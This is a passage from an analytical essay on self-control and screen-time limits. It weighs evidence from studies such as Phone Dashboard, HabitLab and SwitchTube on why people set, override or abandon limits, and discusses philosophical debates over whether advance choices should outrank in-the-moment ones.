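One difference is that gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas phone users set limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks. Passing curiosity and misunderstanding are therefore unlikely to explain the phone limits, because people who had set one by mistake would soon have run into it and could have removed it. A study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), described by Carrera and colleagues, also suggests that experience matters. In that study, demand for commitment was associated with signs of time inconsistency only after workers had repeated exposure to the contracts.

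Twelve weeks of use does less to rule out the other explanations. A person who wants a limit as a reminder will still want it after twelve weeks. The guided set-up and the promise to finish the study may have kept participants under pressure to cooperate. Some may also have kept their limits through inattention, because removing one took a deliberate step.

Errors could also inflate the uptake figure, because a participant needed only one binding limit on any app to be counted. If someone set limits on six apps at random, and each limit had a 30 percent chance of being binding, they would have at least one binding limit 88 percent of the time. People probably chose more carefully than that, because their limits were tight on average. That tightness is much better evidence than the share of people with any binding limit.

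Allcott and colleagues also point to the phone bonus, which gave an even larger estimate of perceived self-control problems than the limits did. It is their best evidence against noisy valuation, since random errors in what people would pay should roughly cancel. It is weaker evidence against a liking for offers, because they offered only one rate and so couldn't compare two positive payments to remove any flat amount people added for the offer itself. At the gym, the excess on the first dollar was about $5 larger than on later ones. Phone users valued their bonus at about $25 more over 20 days than people with no self-control problem would have. If $5 of that came from a liking for offers, about four-fifths of the effect would remain. The flat amount could differ in another group, but it would have to be several times larger to explain the whole result.

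Allcott and colleagues' remaining reason is that people who used limits more also showed other signs of a self-control problem, including higher scores on a survey of phone addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. Carrera and colleagues found almost no such relationship in their gym study. The difference matters because purely random limits would be unrelated to anything else about the person. But Allcott and colleagues' phrase "strong correlations" overstates some of the figures, such as the weak link between the price for keeping the limits and the extra value people placed on the bonus.

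These correlations also can't rule out a general tendency to agree. Every measure in the phone study pointed toward less screen time, so a participant who wanted to be helpful could set tight limits, report feeling addicted and put a high price on the bonus. The gym study exposed this tendency by also making an offer in the opposite direction. A phone study could do the same by offering people money that they would receive only if they used an app for at least a certain time each day. If many of those who wanted limits also accepted that offer, their limits would be weak evidence of temptation.

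The reply makes it unlikely that random error explains most of the demand in the phone study. It does less to rule out reminders, social pressure and the influence of the guided set-up, so the share of people who set a limit is best treated as an upper estimate of how many did so because they expected to be tempted.

### Commitment and measured inconsistency elsewhere

If people want commitment because they know they are inconsistent, demand for it should be related to some independent measure of inconsistency. The evidence is mixed. According to Carrera and colleagues, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) found a positive association in an experiment on effortful tasks. In that study, 59 percent of participants accepted commitment when it was free, but it lost its appeal once it had a price. The drop could mean that participants knew about their inconsistency but didn't think fixing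 it was worth much. It could also mean that they saw almost no value in the restriction and accepted it only because it was free.

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) found in a study of food choice that a third of participants chose to commit, and that people whose choices were inconsistent over time were less likely to do so. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) found a similar pattern with a savings account for people on low incomes. Those who showed signs of being both present-biased and aware of it were less likely to take up the account.

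These findings conflict less than they seem to, because inconsistency and awareness of it affect demand differently. A person who is badly inconsistent but fully naive about it will refuse every commitment device. If naivete is common among the most inconsistent people, uptake could fall as inconsistency rises, even if everyone who commits does so for self-control. The result from Sadoff and colleagues is therefore compatible with the usual interpretation of uptake. John's result and the gym result are harder to reconcile with it, because both include measures of what people believe about themselves. Both results may arise because the contracts carried penalties, which people who know they might fail have more reason to avoid.

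In *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, Zhang and Greiner (2020) tried to separate awareness from inconsistency with a test of working memory, in which participants solved arithmetic problems while remembering letters. They reasoned that people with greater cognitive ability would better predict their own inconsistency. In 2012, 87 participants at an Australian university stated how many weeks they would wait for a larger gift card instead of a smaller one, first for a payment due soon and then for a later one. Participants who would wait longer when both payments were further off counted as present-biased, and those who would wait less long counted as future-biased. The researchers then offered them commitments tailored to their answers.

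Between 16 and 31 percent of the biased participants accepted a free commitment to the option they currently preferred. Charging $2 reduced this to between 3 and 7 percent. Neither inconsistency, nor the memory score, nor the combination of the two predicted who would commit. The combination of present bias and a high memory score did predict interest in a savings commitment, but only in a hypothetical survey question.

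This is weak evidence against the link between awareness and commitment. The sample was small, and a person who is good at remembering letters can still be bad at predicting their own behavior. A more telling result came from offering participants the option they already preferred, with payment three days sooner if they committed to it. The researchers predicted that every biased participant, naive or sophisticated, would accept, but only about half did. Some may have wanted to be able to change their minds, and others may have misjudged the offer, so refusing a commitment can be as hard to interpret as accepting one.

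The way researchers measure demand for commitment may also affect how much they find. *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (Suchy and Toussaert, 2024) reviews more than 50 studies, in which uptake ranged from 11 to 93 percent. Uptake tended to be highest when people ranked their options, lower when they chose directly between them, and lowest when they stated a price. The studies differ in many other ways, so the method may not be the cause. Few of them measured the same people's demand more than once.

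Suchy and Toussaert therefore planned an experiment in which people would use each of the three methods twice to choose between versions of a food-ordering platform with more or fewer types of meal. They give the example of a company deciding whether to build a filter that lets customers hide tempting items. If demand for the filter depends on how the company asks about it, a single survey could lead it to build a filter that few customers would use, or to abandon one that many want.

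## What happens after a limit is set

Phone Dashboard users set limits that would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier phone use, but access to the limits reduced their time on the six most tempting apps by only 22 minutes a day. The two figures are not quite comparable because the 53 minutes include limits on every app, but the limits on Facebook, web browsers, YouTube and Instagram alone would have cut about 44 minutes, twice the actual reduction. Allcott and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to overrides.

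### Two readings of an override

A user who overrides a limit may be giving in to the temptation they set it to resist. Or they may be responding to something they didn't foresee when they set it, such as being ill in bed that evening.

A phone records an override the same way whether it leaves the user better or worse off. Suppose the user from the model of temptation can now dismiss their 2-hour cap. On an ordinary day, they dismiss it and watch for 3 hours, which leaves them $1 worse off by their morning standard than if they had stopped at 2. On a high-value day, they dismiss it and watch for 5 hours, which leaves them $3 better off than if they had stopped at 2. Even the second override is partly due to temptation, because 4 hours would have been better still.

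In the moment, the extra time from overriding the cap seems worth $1 to the user on the ordinary day and $9 on the high-value day. If dismissing the cap took $2 worth of trouble, the user would stop on the ordinary day. On the high-value day, the user would continue and still come out $1 ahead.

Researchers can't observe these values, but three kinds of evidence would help them tell the readings apart.

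| Evidence | If temptation won | If the user had a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choice after a delay | No longer wants the extra time | Still wants it |
| Judgment the next day | Would rather have stopped | Would do the same again |
| Limit the next day | Keeps it, and soon overrides it again | Raises it, or keeps it and rarely overrides it |

People can regret overriding a limit even when it was worthwhile. Suppose that on a special evening, half an hour of video gives a user 12 units of pleasure and the lost sleep does 9 units of harm. By morning the pleasure is over and the user is tired, so they may well say yes if asked whether they wish they had gone to bed. It would be better to ask whether they would want to be able to override the limit on another evening like that one.

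In the Phone Dashboard experiment, changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people could not loosen a limit to give in to a passing temptation. The limit they chose for the next day is therefore more informative than it would be on most phones. Most of the limit group still had a binding limit at the end. If most people had learned from snoozing that their limits were too strict, more of them would probably have loosened or dropped them. This is some evidence that people snoozed because of temptation, but people who occasionally had good reasons to continue would also have kept their limits, and so would people who never got round to changing them.

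### Delay as a test

Allcott and colleagues built a test of the first kind into their experiment. Users who reached a limit could snooze it by asking for as many extra minutes as they wanted, but the minutes started only after a delay. The researchers randomly gave each person in the limit group a delay of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or no way to snooze. Roughly 230 of the group's 1,160 or so people had each version. In the main study, the researchers compare only people with and without limits, and they leave the differences between delays for a separate paper.

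The formula for present bias shows why a delay might separate the two kinds of override. In the earlier example, where β is 0.6, the user doesn't want an extra half hour of evening video when asked at breakfast, but does want it at nine in the evening. Suppose the half hour can't start for 20 minutes, and that 20 minutes away counts as the future. Then β reduces the pleasure as well as the next day's loss, as it did at breakfast, and the user doesn't ask for the half hour.

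On the special evening, when the pleasure is 12 units, the half hour is worth 12 − 0.6 × 9 = 6.6 units if it starts at once and 0.6 × (12 − 9) = 1.8 units if it starts after the delay, so the user asks for it in both cases. A long enough delay therefore makes the nine o'clock decision similar to the one at breakfast, except that the user now knows what kind of evening it is.

If most snoozes come from brief temptation, people who must wait a few minutes for an extension should request far fewer than people who get one immediately. The difference should be smaller if most snoozes come from good reasons. Requests are a better test than what users do after the wait, because by then the video is immediately available and tempting again.

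A drop in requests would still have more than one possible explanation. Waiting is a nuisance, so it also discourages some people with good reasons, and some good reasons no longer apply after the wait. Someone following a recipe video while cooking dinner can't wait 20 minutes for the next step. People can also spend the wait on another app.

People who have learned that they can't snooze may set looser limits and so reach them less often. A count of snoozes alone could then make the strictest version look best only because its users had stopped setting tight limits. Since the delays were assigned at random, researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing whole groups on outcomes such as the limits they set, their total screen time and how satisfied they were with it.

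### How long temptation lasts

A delay works as a test only if it outlasts the temptation. In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2025) used purchases on an American mobile platform to estimate how long the temptation lasts. The platform sold a drama series in 80 one-minute episodes, which users unlocked with tokens. Larger packages of tokens were cheaper per episode, and the platform gave no refunds. A person who expected to watch most of the series should therefore have bought a large package at the start, but many users bought small packages repeatedly.

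Bao used the size of the packages to infer that buyers intended to watch for 28 minutes on average. They actually watched for 51 minutes. About 39 percent spent more than they needed to, and Bao puts the average overpayment at $5.51.

In Bao's model, each minute of video has a value, x, compared with doing something else. Temptation adds an amount κ (kappa) to the value of each of the next χ (chi) minutes, but not to later ones. Suppose x is slightly negative, κ is large and χ is 5. The user wants to watch for five more minutes and then stop. But temptation always applies to the next five minutes, so five minutes later they want another five. According to the 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues, roughly a third of participants in the Phone Dashboard baseline survey said they often or always told themselves "just a few more minutes" before putting the phone down.

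Bao estimates that the average minute of the drama was worth −1.1 cents to users, and that temptation added 19 cents and covered the next 4.7 minutes on average. If scrolling works the same way, a 2-minute delay would often be too short to outlast temptation, while a 5-minute delay would be about long enough for the average user. Lengthening the delay from 5 to 20 minutes would then mostly affect people with unusually long temptations and people with good reasons to continue.

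Bao also uses the model to simulate breaks that nobody has imposed. Temptation costs the average user 45 cents over the series. A two-minute advertising break before each purchase of tokens would reduce that to 34 cents, and a ten-minute break to 20 cents. Making each episode seven minutes long would cut the loss by about 18 percent, because a user whose temptation lasts three minutes has less reason to start a seven-minute episode than a one-minute one. When Bao extends the model to free short videos on a platform like TikTok, a ten-minute break after every 15 minutes of use would remove about 71 percent of the loss.

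Bao inferred these figures from purchases, without measuring cravings, and assumed that users are naive about their temptation. A second purchase is open to the same two readings as an override. A user might buy a small package to try out the series, then buy another because it turned out to be good. Bao's best evidence against this explanation is that 69 percent of users who had bought the smallest package bought more tokens at the next decision, and the rate was much the same however many episodes they had already seen. People who were only sampling should have switched to a larger package once they knew they liked the show. With a serial story, though, viewers may stay unsure whether the next part will be worth the money, so learning could explain some of the repeat purchases.

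### How people weaken their own rules

An override lifts a limit for one evening, but people can also weaken a restriction gradually until little of it is left. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, observed this among users of HabitLab, a free browser extension that helps people spend less time on sites they choose. Its milder measures include a timer at the top of the page, and its harsher ones block scrolling or close the tab after a countdown. In a test with 14,834 users, the median visit to Facebook lasted 199 seconds with no measure in place, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one.

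When people installed HabitLab, it prompted them to choose how strict it should be. Among the 8,372 who answered, "no intervention" was the least popular choice. HabitLab then repeated the prompt from time to time as users opened a distracting site. Kovacs and colleagues followed the 1,240 people who answered at least 200 times. Most of them chose some kind of restriction at first, but by the 200th answer, 73 percent chose none.

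In a further study of 644 HabitLab users, people who had just chosen a restriction level could say whether they wanted to be asked again on their next visit, in an hour, in a day or in a week. The most common combination was to choose no restriction and to be asked again on the next visit. Yet users rarely went back to a restriction once they had settled into choosing none. Assuming that users would repeat their last answer predicted their choices with 93 percent accuracy, even in a simulation where HabitLab asked at most once a week.

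Kovacs and colleagues suggest that people wanted to enjoy the lapse without feeling that they had given up. Naivete would look like this in the β model, where the user keeps expecting to be stricter next time but lapses again.

But asking for the question again is weak evidence of that belief, because the median user took only 1.55 seconds to answer it. A person who wanted help on only one visit in 20 might reasonably answer it every time to keep the option. Kovacs and colleagues point out that some people may have installed HabitLab to get through a deadline that had since passed, or found that the measures stopped working. Others may have liked the question as a reminder, although visits were no shorter when it appeared.

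The Phone Dashboard limits lasted much better than HabitLab's. The comparison is rough, because the researchers paid Phone Dashboard's users and guided them through the set-up, whereas HabitLab's users were unpaid and found the tool themselves. But the tools' designs should matter too. HabitLab asked people to renew their restriction just as they were opening the site, when temptation was strongest, while Phone Dashboard's limits stayed in force by default.

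Asking too often also led people to drop out. In a randomized experiment with 1,108 users, Kovacs and colleagues found that people who saw the question on a quarter of their visits dropped out at a rate 22 percent lower than people who saw it every time. The dropout rate was not clearly lower among people who never saw the question than among those who saw it every time. Occasional questions may remind people that the tool is there and give them a sense of control.

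### Limits that increase use

A user can also obey a limit and still spend more time than they would have without one. Nesi, in *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, describes ten experiments from a 2023 preprint by Silverman, Srna and Etkin, *Does Setting a Time Limit Affect Time Spent?* In one, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, set a limit with the app's own tool, and then used the app for two more days. In the others, more than 3,000 adults had five or six minutes to divide between something enjoyable, such as browsing Pinterest, and dull but paid transcription work. Some first set a time limit for the enjoyable activity, after which a reminder would interrupt them.

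In nearly all the experiments, the limits did not reduce time on the enjoyable activity, and in most cases they increased it, even though the extra browsing cost people money. Most participants didn't notice. In one experiment, 51 percent thought the limit had reduced their browsing, 40 percent thought it had made no difference, and only 8 percent correctly said they had browsed more because of it.

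Silverman and colleagues explain the increase by comparing it with budgeting. Someone who allows themselves $10 a month for coffee may come to see it as coffee money and spend it all. Similarly, someone who sets a four-minute limit may feel free to browse for four minutes when they would otherwise have stopped after two. In one experiment, people's sense of how much time they were free to spend partly accounted for the increase. In another, people felt better about extra minutes on Pinterest when those minutes fell within a limit than when they had no limit.

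Very low limits did reduce use. A final experiment randomly assigned people to choose a limit of three to four minutes, to choose one of 10 to 40 seconds, or to have no limit. People with limits of 10 to 40 seconds browsed for less time than people with none. In the TikTok study, only the 29 percent who chose the lowest option, 40 minutes a day, cut their use. The largest group, 45 percent, chose 60 minutes, although most of them had been using TikTok for much less than that.

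The TikTok result is weaker evidence than the final experiment. Everyone in the TikTok study set a limit, so there was no comparison group, and people who picked the lowest option may already have been more determined to cut down. The other experiments had comparison groups but lasted only minutes, and their limits were reminders that people could ignore. The researchers also told participants to set a limit, so many probably didn't want one. Nesi's account doesn't give the size of the increases in minutes.

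These findings are consistent with the reduction in the phone study. Phone Dashboard closed the app when time ran out, and its users set limits well below their earlier use, as did the people who benefited in these experiments. Budgeting matters most when limits are loose. Under standard theory, a 60-minute cap has no effect on a person who watches for 25 minutes a day, but if that person starts to treat the hour as an allowance, the cap may lead them to watch for 40. Because they never reach the limit, the record shows no override and the limit appears to have worked. Nesi suggests that TikTok's 60-minute default for teenagers may have this effect on those who would have used the app less.

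### Restrictions that are too weak or unnecessary

A person who knows they have a self-control problem can still choose a restriction that is too weak to help. The partially naive user from the earlier example has a β of 0.6 but thinks it is 0.65. They expect the extra half hour of video to seem worth 6 − 0.65 × 9 = 0.15 units in the moment, so they choose a limit that takes 0.2 units of effort to dismiss, which they think will be just enough to stop them. That evening, the half hour seems worth 0.6 units, so they dismiss the limit and keep watching. They lose as much sleep as they would have without the limit, and they have wasted 0.2 units of effort as well.

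A much stronger deterrent would have worked, but it would also have penalized the user more on special evenings, when they should keep watching. The user therefore has a reason to choose the weakest deterrent they think will work, and even a small error about β can lead them to choose one that is too weak.

John found signs of this mistake in a savings experiment in the Philippines, reported in *When Commitment Fails*. A bank offered half of the study's 913 participants, all from low-income areas, an account with fixed deposits every week or two. Clients chose the penalty they would pay to charity if they missed the plan. Of the people offered the account, 27 percent opened one. Of those, 55 percent defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

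More than half of the defaults came immediately after people opened the account, and most clients either stopped at once or completed the whole plan. Bad luck doesn't explain this pattern well, because illness or lost income would strike at different times over the months of a savings plan. John's preferred explanation is that the penalties were too low. Signs of present bias alone predicted who would default but not who would open an account. People who also seemed aware of their bias were less likely to open one, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less often.

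John measured awareness indirectly, by combining inconsistent choices with how tempted people said they felt. Some clients may instead have been too optimistic about their income or given in to persuasive marketing. Despite the defaults, people who were offered the account had an average of 429 pesos more in the bank than the comparison group by the date of their savings goal, even after penalties and including those who turned it down. A commitment device can therefore raise average savings even when most people who choose it fail and pay a penalty.

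When a phone limit fails, its owner usually loses a few seconds rather than a day's wage, so people can experiment with little risk. A paid blocker or a cash penalty for scrolling is closer to John's account because the user can lose money.

Other people restrict themselves when they don't need to. In their experiment with distracting YouTube videos, Ek and Samahita found that the people who had offered too much to remove the videos were pessimists. They had expected a bigger slowdown in their work than other participants did, but the videos slowed them less. Ek and Samahita also cite a 2015 study by Royer, Stehr and Sydnor in which people who already went to the gym often were more likely to want a commitment to go.

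People who commit too much tend to underrate their self-control, while those who commit too little tend to overrate it. The second group was larger in the YouTube experiment. An easy override suits the first group, since they can drop a restriction once they find they don't need it, but it does little for the second, who need firmer limits than they think.

### A restriction with an off switch

In a 2023 study, Lukoff and colleagues tested a soft restriction that users could turn off at any moment without penalty. They built SwitchTube, an app for watching YouTube videos, and recruited 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. The app had no time limit. Its Focus version opened with a search bar, hid recommendations unless the user asked for them, and never played the next video automatically. Its Explore version opened with an endless supply of recommended videos and played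 the next one automatically. The Switch version let people move between the two as they liked.

Each participant used each version for a week and rated their sessions from 1 to 7 for how much they felt in control, how satisfied they were and how well the session supported their personal goals. The table gives the medians.

| Version | Minutes in the week | Control | Satisfaction | Support for goals |
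|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 117 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Focus | 145 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Switch | 107 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Focus and Switch both did significantly better than Explore on all three ratings. Switch did significantly better than Focus only on satisfaction, so there is little evidence that the off switch itself helped. Everyone also used Switch last, after a week with each of the other versions, so its higher ratings may partly reflect practice.

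People switched modes a median of 8.5 times in the week, some at first out of curiosity. Later, many would search for a video in Focus, watch it, and then turn on Explore to see related videos. In a log, this would look like abandoning the restriction halfway through a session, but by their own account they had done what they came for and were now happy to browse. Lukoff and colleagues think the restriction helped because it kept distractions out of sight at the start, so people didn't have to resist them.

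The switch may have been easier to handle than it would be on YouTube itself. The researchers couldn't access personalized recommendations, so Explore offered generic popular videos, and they deliberately worsened its search results by adding "viral" to every query. They also didn't record how much time participants spent on the real YouTube during those weeks.

In a survey before the trial, 606 YouTube users listed 817 things they wanted to change about their use. Of these, 37 percent were about spending less time, and about 51 percent were about the kind of video, such as more educational content or fewer meaningless clips. A daily time cap treats all viewing alike, so a person who wants more tutorials and fewer junk videos may well dismiss the cap when it interrupts a tutorial.

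## Whether the choice to set a limit outranks the choice to keep scrolling

At breakfast, a user sets a 30-minute limit on a video app, then dismisses it at nine in the evening. Sometimes the user has a good reason to override the limit, such as an unforeseen illness. But suppose nothing has changed since breakfast except that the user now wants to keep watching. The same person made both choices, and each is some evidence of what they want. A friend, a regulator or the app's designer who wants to do right by the user still has to decide which choice to respect, and can't decide that from the two choices alone.

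Many people would favor the choice to set a limit because it looks like the user's reflective preference, meaning what a person wants after thinking it over, when not tempted. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a preference deserves more weight because it was formed away from temptation.

### Judging by what people choose in advance

Most economists who work on present bias side with the advance choice. In his 2018 lecture, Laibson writes that economists commonly treat present bias as an error and remove it when they judge how well off someone is. This is called the long-run criterion. It keeps ordinary patience, δ, and sets β to 1:

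U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

In the earlier example, half an hour of video gives 6 units of pleasure now and takes away 9 units tomorrow. With δ at 1, watching is worth 6 − 9 = −3 units, so the limit should take priority, however attractive watching seems at nine o'clock.

Allcott and colleagues use the same standard to distinguish addictive features of an app from merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. An engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time on the app in future. Both kinds increase the time people spend on the app, but by this standard only addictive features make them worse off.

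The best argument for the long-run criterion is that the user already accepts it for almost every evening. Laibson points out that a present-biased person agrees with the criterion about any trade-off between future dates. On Monday, the user wants to stop after 30 minutes on Thursday, and when Thursday comes, they still want to stop after 30 minutes on Friday. They reject the limit only for the current evening, so a friend who holds them to it isn't imposing values they don't share.

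But the agreement among the user's judgments on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are made before Thursday, when the user will watch the video. If judging in advance distorts the user's view, it distorts all three judgments, so counting them separately adds no evidence.

The formula also doesn't show which view is distorted. At nine o'clock, the user acts as if the half hour were worth 6 − 0.6 × 9 = 0.6 units. Dividing both terms by 0.6 leaves the choice unchanged and gives 10 − 9 = 1. The user's behavior therefore fits two explanations equally well. Either the pleasure is worth 6 and the evening user gives tomorrow's loss too little weight, or the pleasure is worth 10 and the breakfast user, who isn't feeling it, values it at only 6. Economists who set β to 1 have chosen the first explanation, and they need a reason beyond the choices themselves.

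### Leaving the conflict open

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) consider someone who prefers one option at the time of consumption and the other a period earlier. Some people would trust the earlier choice because distance protects it from lapses of self-control. Others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel endorse neither view and argue that patterns of choice cannot show which is right.

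Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious rule. One option is unambiguously better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the time of day or other conditions of the choice. They prove that this ranking contains no cycles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. They also prove that it settles more comparisons than any other ranking that never overrules a choice.

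For the half hour of video, the rule gives an answer only when a cap would not change what the user does. If the loss tomorrow is more than 10 units, the user declines the video both at breakfast and at nine, so the rule ranks stopping higher. If the loss is less than 6, the user chooses to watch at both times, so the rule ranks watching higher. Between 6 and 10, where a cap would change what the user does, the two choices conflict and the rule ranks neither above the other.

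The rule is more useful when there are many possible amounts of use. In the example where the user's ideal was 2 hours in the morning and 3 hours in the moment, the two preferences conflict only between 2 and 3 hours. At both times, the user prefers 3 hours to 4 and 2 hours to 1, so a design that kept them watching for 4 hours would be bad for them whichever preference counts.

Bernheim and Rangel also allow economists to set some choices aside, for example because the situation confused or manipulated the person. They ask economists to state such judgments openly and justify them by objective criteria where possible. Economists could set aside either choice on these grounds. If the next video started automatically and the user never noticed that the limit had passed, the extra viewing is weak evidence of what they wanted. The same is true of the limit if they misread the settings menu and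 capped the wrong app. Bernheim and Rangel don't reject the long-run criterion outright, and they look for arguments that might justify it.

When the 30 minutes are up, the app must either stop or keep playing, so a designer can't act on a verdict of "ambiguous". That is a fair objection to using the rule alone, but it doesn't make the long-run criterion correct. Anyone who wants to rank the choice to set a limit against the choice to keep scrolling has to look for evidence outside those two choices.

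### Two selves and no referee

The economist Schelling doubted that there is always a right answer about which choice outranks the other. His lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) gives the example of booking a hotel room. Someone who knows they will want to watch the late film usually makes sure the room has a television, but sometimes they ask for a room without one for that very reason.

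In the usual case, a person manages their changing moods by giving each a fair turn. In the second case, Schelling thinks this management is missing, and people act as if two selves took turns in command, each with strong views about what the other should do. He considers this a sometimes useful way to describe people, without insisting that the two selves literally exist.

Schelling's main example is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Sailors hold Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab understands what is happening and begs them not to do it. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, since he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. He then wondered what the thanks would prove, because neither the man who gives thanks afterwards nor the man who calmly agrees in advance is facing the iron when he does so. Schelling concluded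 that he could take sides but could not show that saving the man's life was worth the pain.

A user who sets a cap at breakfast is in a similar position, with far less at stake, and gives up nothing at that moment. Schelling noticed the same slant in his own work. He wrote about self-control only when he was awake, so he left out the view of the self that would rather stay in bed. Surveys about ideal screen time probably have this slant too, because people fill them in when they are not absorbed in a feed.

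Schelling thinks both selves can be genuine. If they are, the task is to treat them fairly. For the user torn between 2 hours and 3, that might mean a cap neither self would have picked, such as 2½ hours.

Schelling credits one reply to the philosopher Jon Elster, who observes that usually one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which cares only about the current episode. Elster proposes treating the planner as the authentic self. This fits scrolling well, since people set limits in the morning for the evening but seldom spend the evening arranging to scroll more the next morning. But planning shows only that a self is good at getting what it wants. A person with anorexia may plan meals with great care, and Schelling uses anorexia to show why outsiders shouldn't always side with restraint.

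### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a reason to favour some desires that doesn't depend on when a person has them. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another video, from second-order desires, which are desires about those desires, such as wishing one didn't want the video. His standard case is the unwilling addict, who takes the drug because of a desire he wishes he didn't have. In Frankfurt's view, people's will is their own when they act on desires they reflectively endorse, and the addict is estranged from his will because he doesn't endorse the desire he acts on.

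*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this idea to recommender systems. Brown calls the match between what people do and what they endorse "volitional alignment" and argues that current systems undermine it because they learn mainly from behaviour such as clicks and watch time. Brown gives six possible explanations for a user who skips one video and spends twelve seconds on the next, and the system records the same twelve seconds in each case. For example, the user may enjoy such videos and want more, may think them a waste of time, may have watched out of dislike, or may have stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking.

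Brown then notes that participants in the Phone Dashboard experiment kept using limits, and links this to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. If the link holds, the limit expresses what users endorse, and they override it because of a desire they don't identify with.

Brown's own argument about watch time also applies to limits. Brown draws on Amartya Sen, who argued that actions alone don't reveal what a person prefers. Someone lighting a cigarette may be enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of buying another pack. Setting a limit is also an action, and people do it for different reasons. One user is ashamed of wanting the videos and wishes the desire would go away. Another is happy to want them but has to be up at six. A third would watch longer if the videos were better, and a fourth only wants to know when half an hour has passed.

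Of these four, only the first clearly has a second-order desire against scrolling. The second wants both videos and sleep, and doesn't object to either desire. If the first user dismisses the cap, they act on a desire they reject, whereas the second may just have decided that the videos matter more than sleep tonight. Setting a limit therefore doesn't imply that someone reflectively endorses less use, even if they set it voluntarily and kept it for months.

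People may also form the endorsement only when asked about it. Brown accepts that people construct some preferences when prompted, and gives the example of a frustrated lawyer who starts to think about becoming a painter after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. The survey questions that guided Phone Dashboard participants through setting limits may have had the same effect on people who had never thought about their ideal screen time. A view formed this way can be sincere and lasting, but the researchers would have helped create it, so its appearance in the survey isn't evidence that participants already held it.

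Second-order desires can themselves be mistaken or borrowed. The lawyer in Brown's example chose her career to please her parents. Had she absorbed their values more completely, she might have endorsed that wish too. Brown deals with this partly by making self-understanding a second requirement for authenticity. People need to know enough about themselves to form desires that suit them. On this account, a cap is better evidence of what someone endorses if they know both what they gain from the app and what they lose by using it.

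### Doubts about a hidden rational self

Other critics think the search for the real preference is misguided. In "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that much of behavioural welfare economics treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist's job is then to strip away the errors and find out what the agent wants. They call this preference purification and object that psychology gives no grounds for believing in such an agent.

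On this view, setting β to 1 doesn't reveal that a user truly wants to stop at 30 minutes. A person can know every relevant fact, reason well, and still want videos more when tired in the evening than when fresh in the morning. Since this change in preference involves no error, the person need not have a consistent underlying preference.

In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), Rizzo and Whitman make a similar point about present bias. They argue that inconsistency between two choices doesn't show which is mistaken, and that economists who favour the patient choice add their own value judgment. Bernheim shares part of this worry. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) criticises welfare standards that depend on possibly unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives.

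These objections are strongest against an outsider who calculates someone's ideal use and treats the rest as a mistake, as in the estimate that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day. They are weaker against a designer who enforces a cap the user asked for, because the designer does not have to infer what the user wants. People complain about their own scrolling and ask for help with it, and a designer can take them at their word without a theory of an inner agent. But tapping "ignore" is also a request, so the critics' point still applies in a milder form. A designer who refuses that request needs a better reason than that the request for a cap sounded more sensible.

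### How an advance choice can go wrong

Even someone who accepts the long-run criterion shouldn't honour every limit, because the criterion corrects for present bias but not for mistaken forecasts. If the half hour turns out to give 12 units of pleasure when the user expected 6, watching is worth 12 − 9 = +3 units with β at 1, so the cap was wrong by the long-run criterion.

People predicting how they will feel later tend to assume they will feel much as they do now, which economists call projection bias. A rested person at breakfast may underestimate how welcome an undemanding video will be after a ten-hour shift. The bias can also affect the evening user, who is comfortable on the sofa and doesn't think about how they will feel when the alarm goes off.

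A limit can also come from other people's disapproval. Someone might read that two hours of screen time is the healthy maximum, cap their phone at two hours, and then notice that half of that time goes on calls with a sister abroad. Schelling observes that people have their own stakes in how others behave, so their advice about self-control is seldom impartial. The objection to binding vows he found most persuasive was that employers, judges or spouses might demand "voluntary" ones. A phone's settings look the same whether the user chose a cap freely or set it because a partner insisted.

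Still, people get most of their values from others, and that doesn't make those values false. The useful test is whether the user still wants the cap after thinking about what they personally gain and lose from the app, and would keep it if nobody else knew.

Mood is another source of error. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, remarks that more people give up smoking on New Year's Day than on any other day, and that many relapse in January. People may abandon screen-time limits just as easily if they set them after a bad night or a worrying article.

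In *Patience Across Payday*, Dykstra (2024) tested whether demand for commitment varies with circumstances. Dykstra recruited 1,229 Americans from an online marketplace for small tasks, all of whom were paid monthly and had a main source of income elsewhere. Each had a 1 percent chance of winning $50 and chose when they would receive it, either on a payday at least a month away or three weeks after that payday. Choosing the later date prevented them from spending the money early in the month. Dykstra randomly assigned people to make this choice one day after their payday or 11, 8, 5 or 2 days before it.

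The day after payday, 34.5 percent of people chose the later of two payment dates. Eight days before payday, the share was 11.8 percentage points higher, and the difference was 16.2 points among people with only one main source of income. More people also said they were low on cash eight days before payday (68 percent) than just after it (57 percent). Present bias can't easily explain the difference in choices, since both payments were at least a month away. The most likely explanation is that feeling short of money made people think about being short again.

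The result only partly supports the idea that hardship raises demand for commitment. On the other three days before payday, uptake did not differ reliably from uptake just after it. Dykstra also predicted a stronger effect among low-income households but did not find one. The offer also mentioned that many people run low on cash towards the end of the month, which may have encouraged some to commit.

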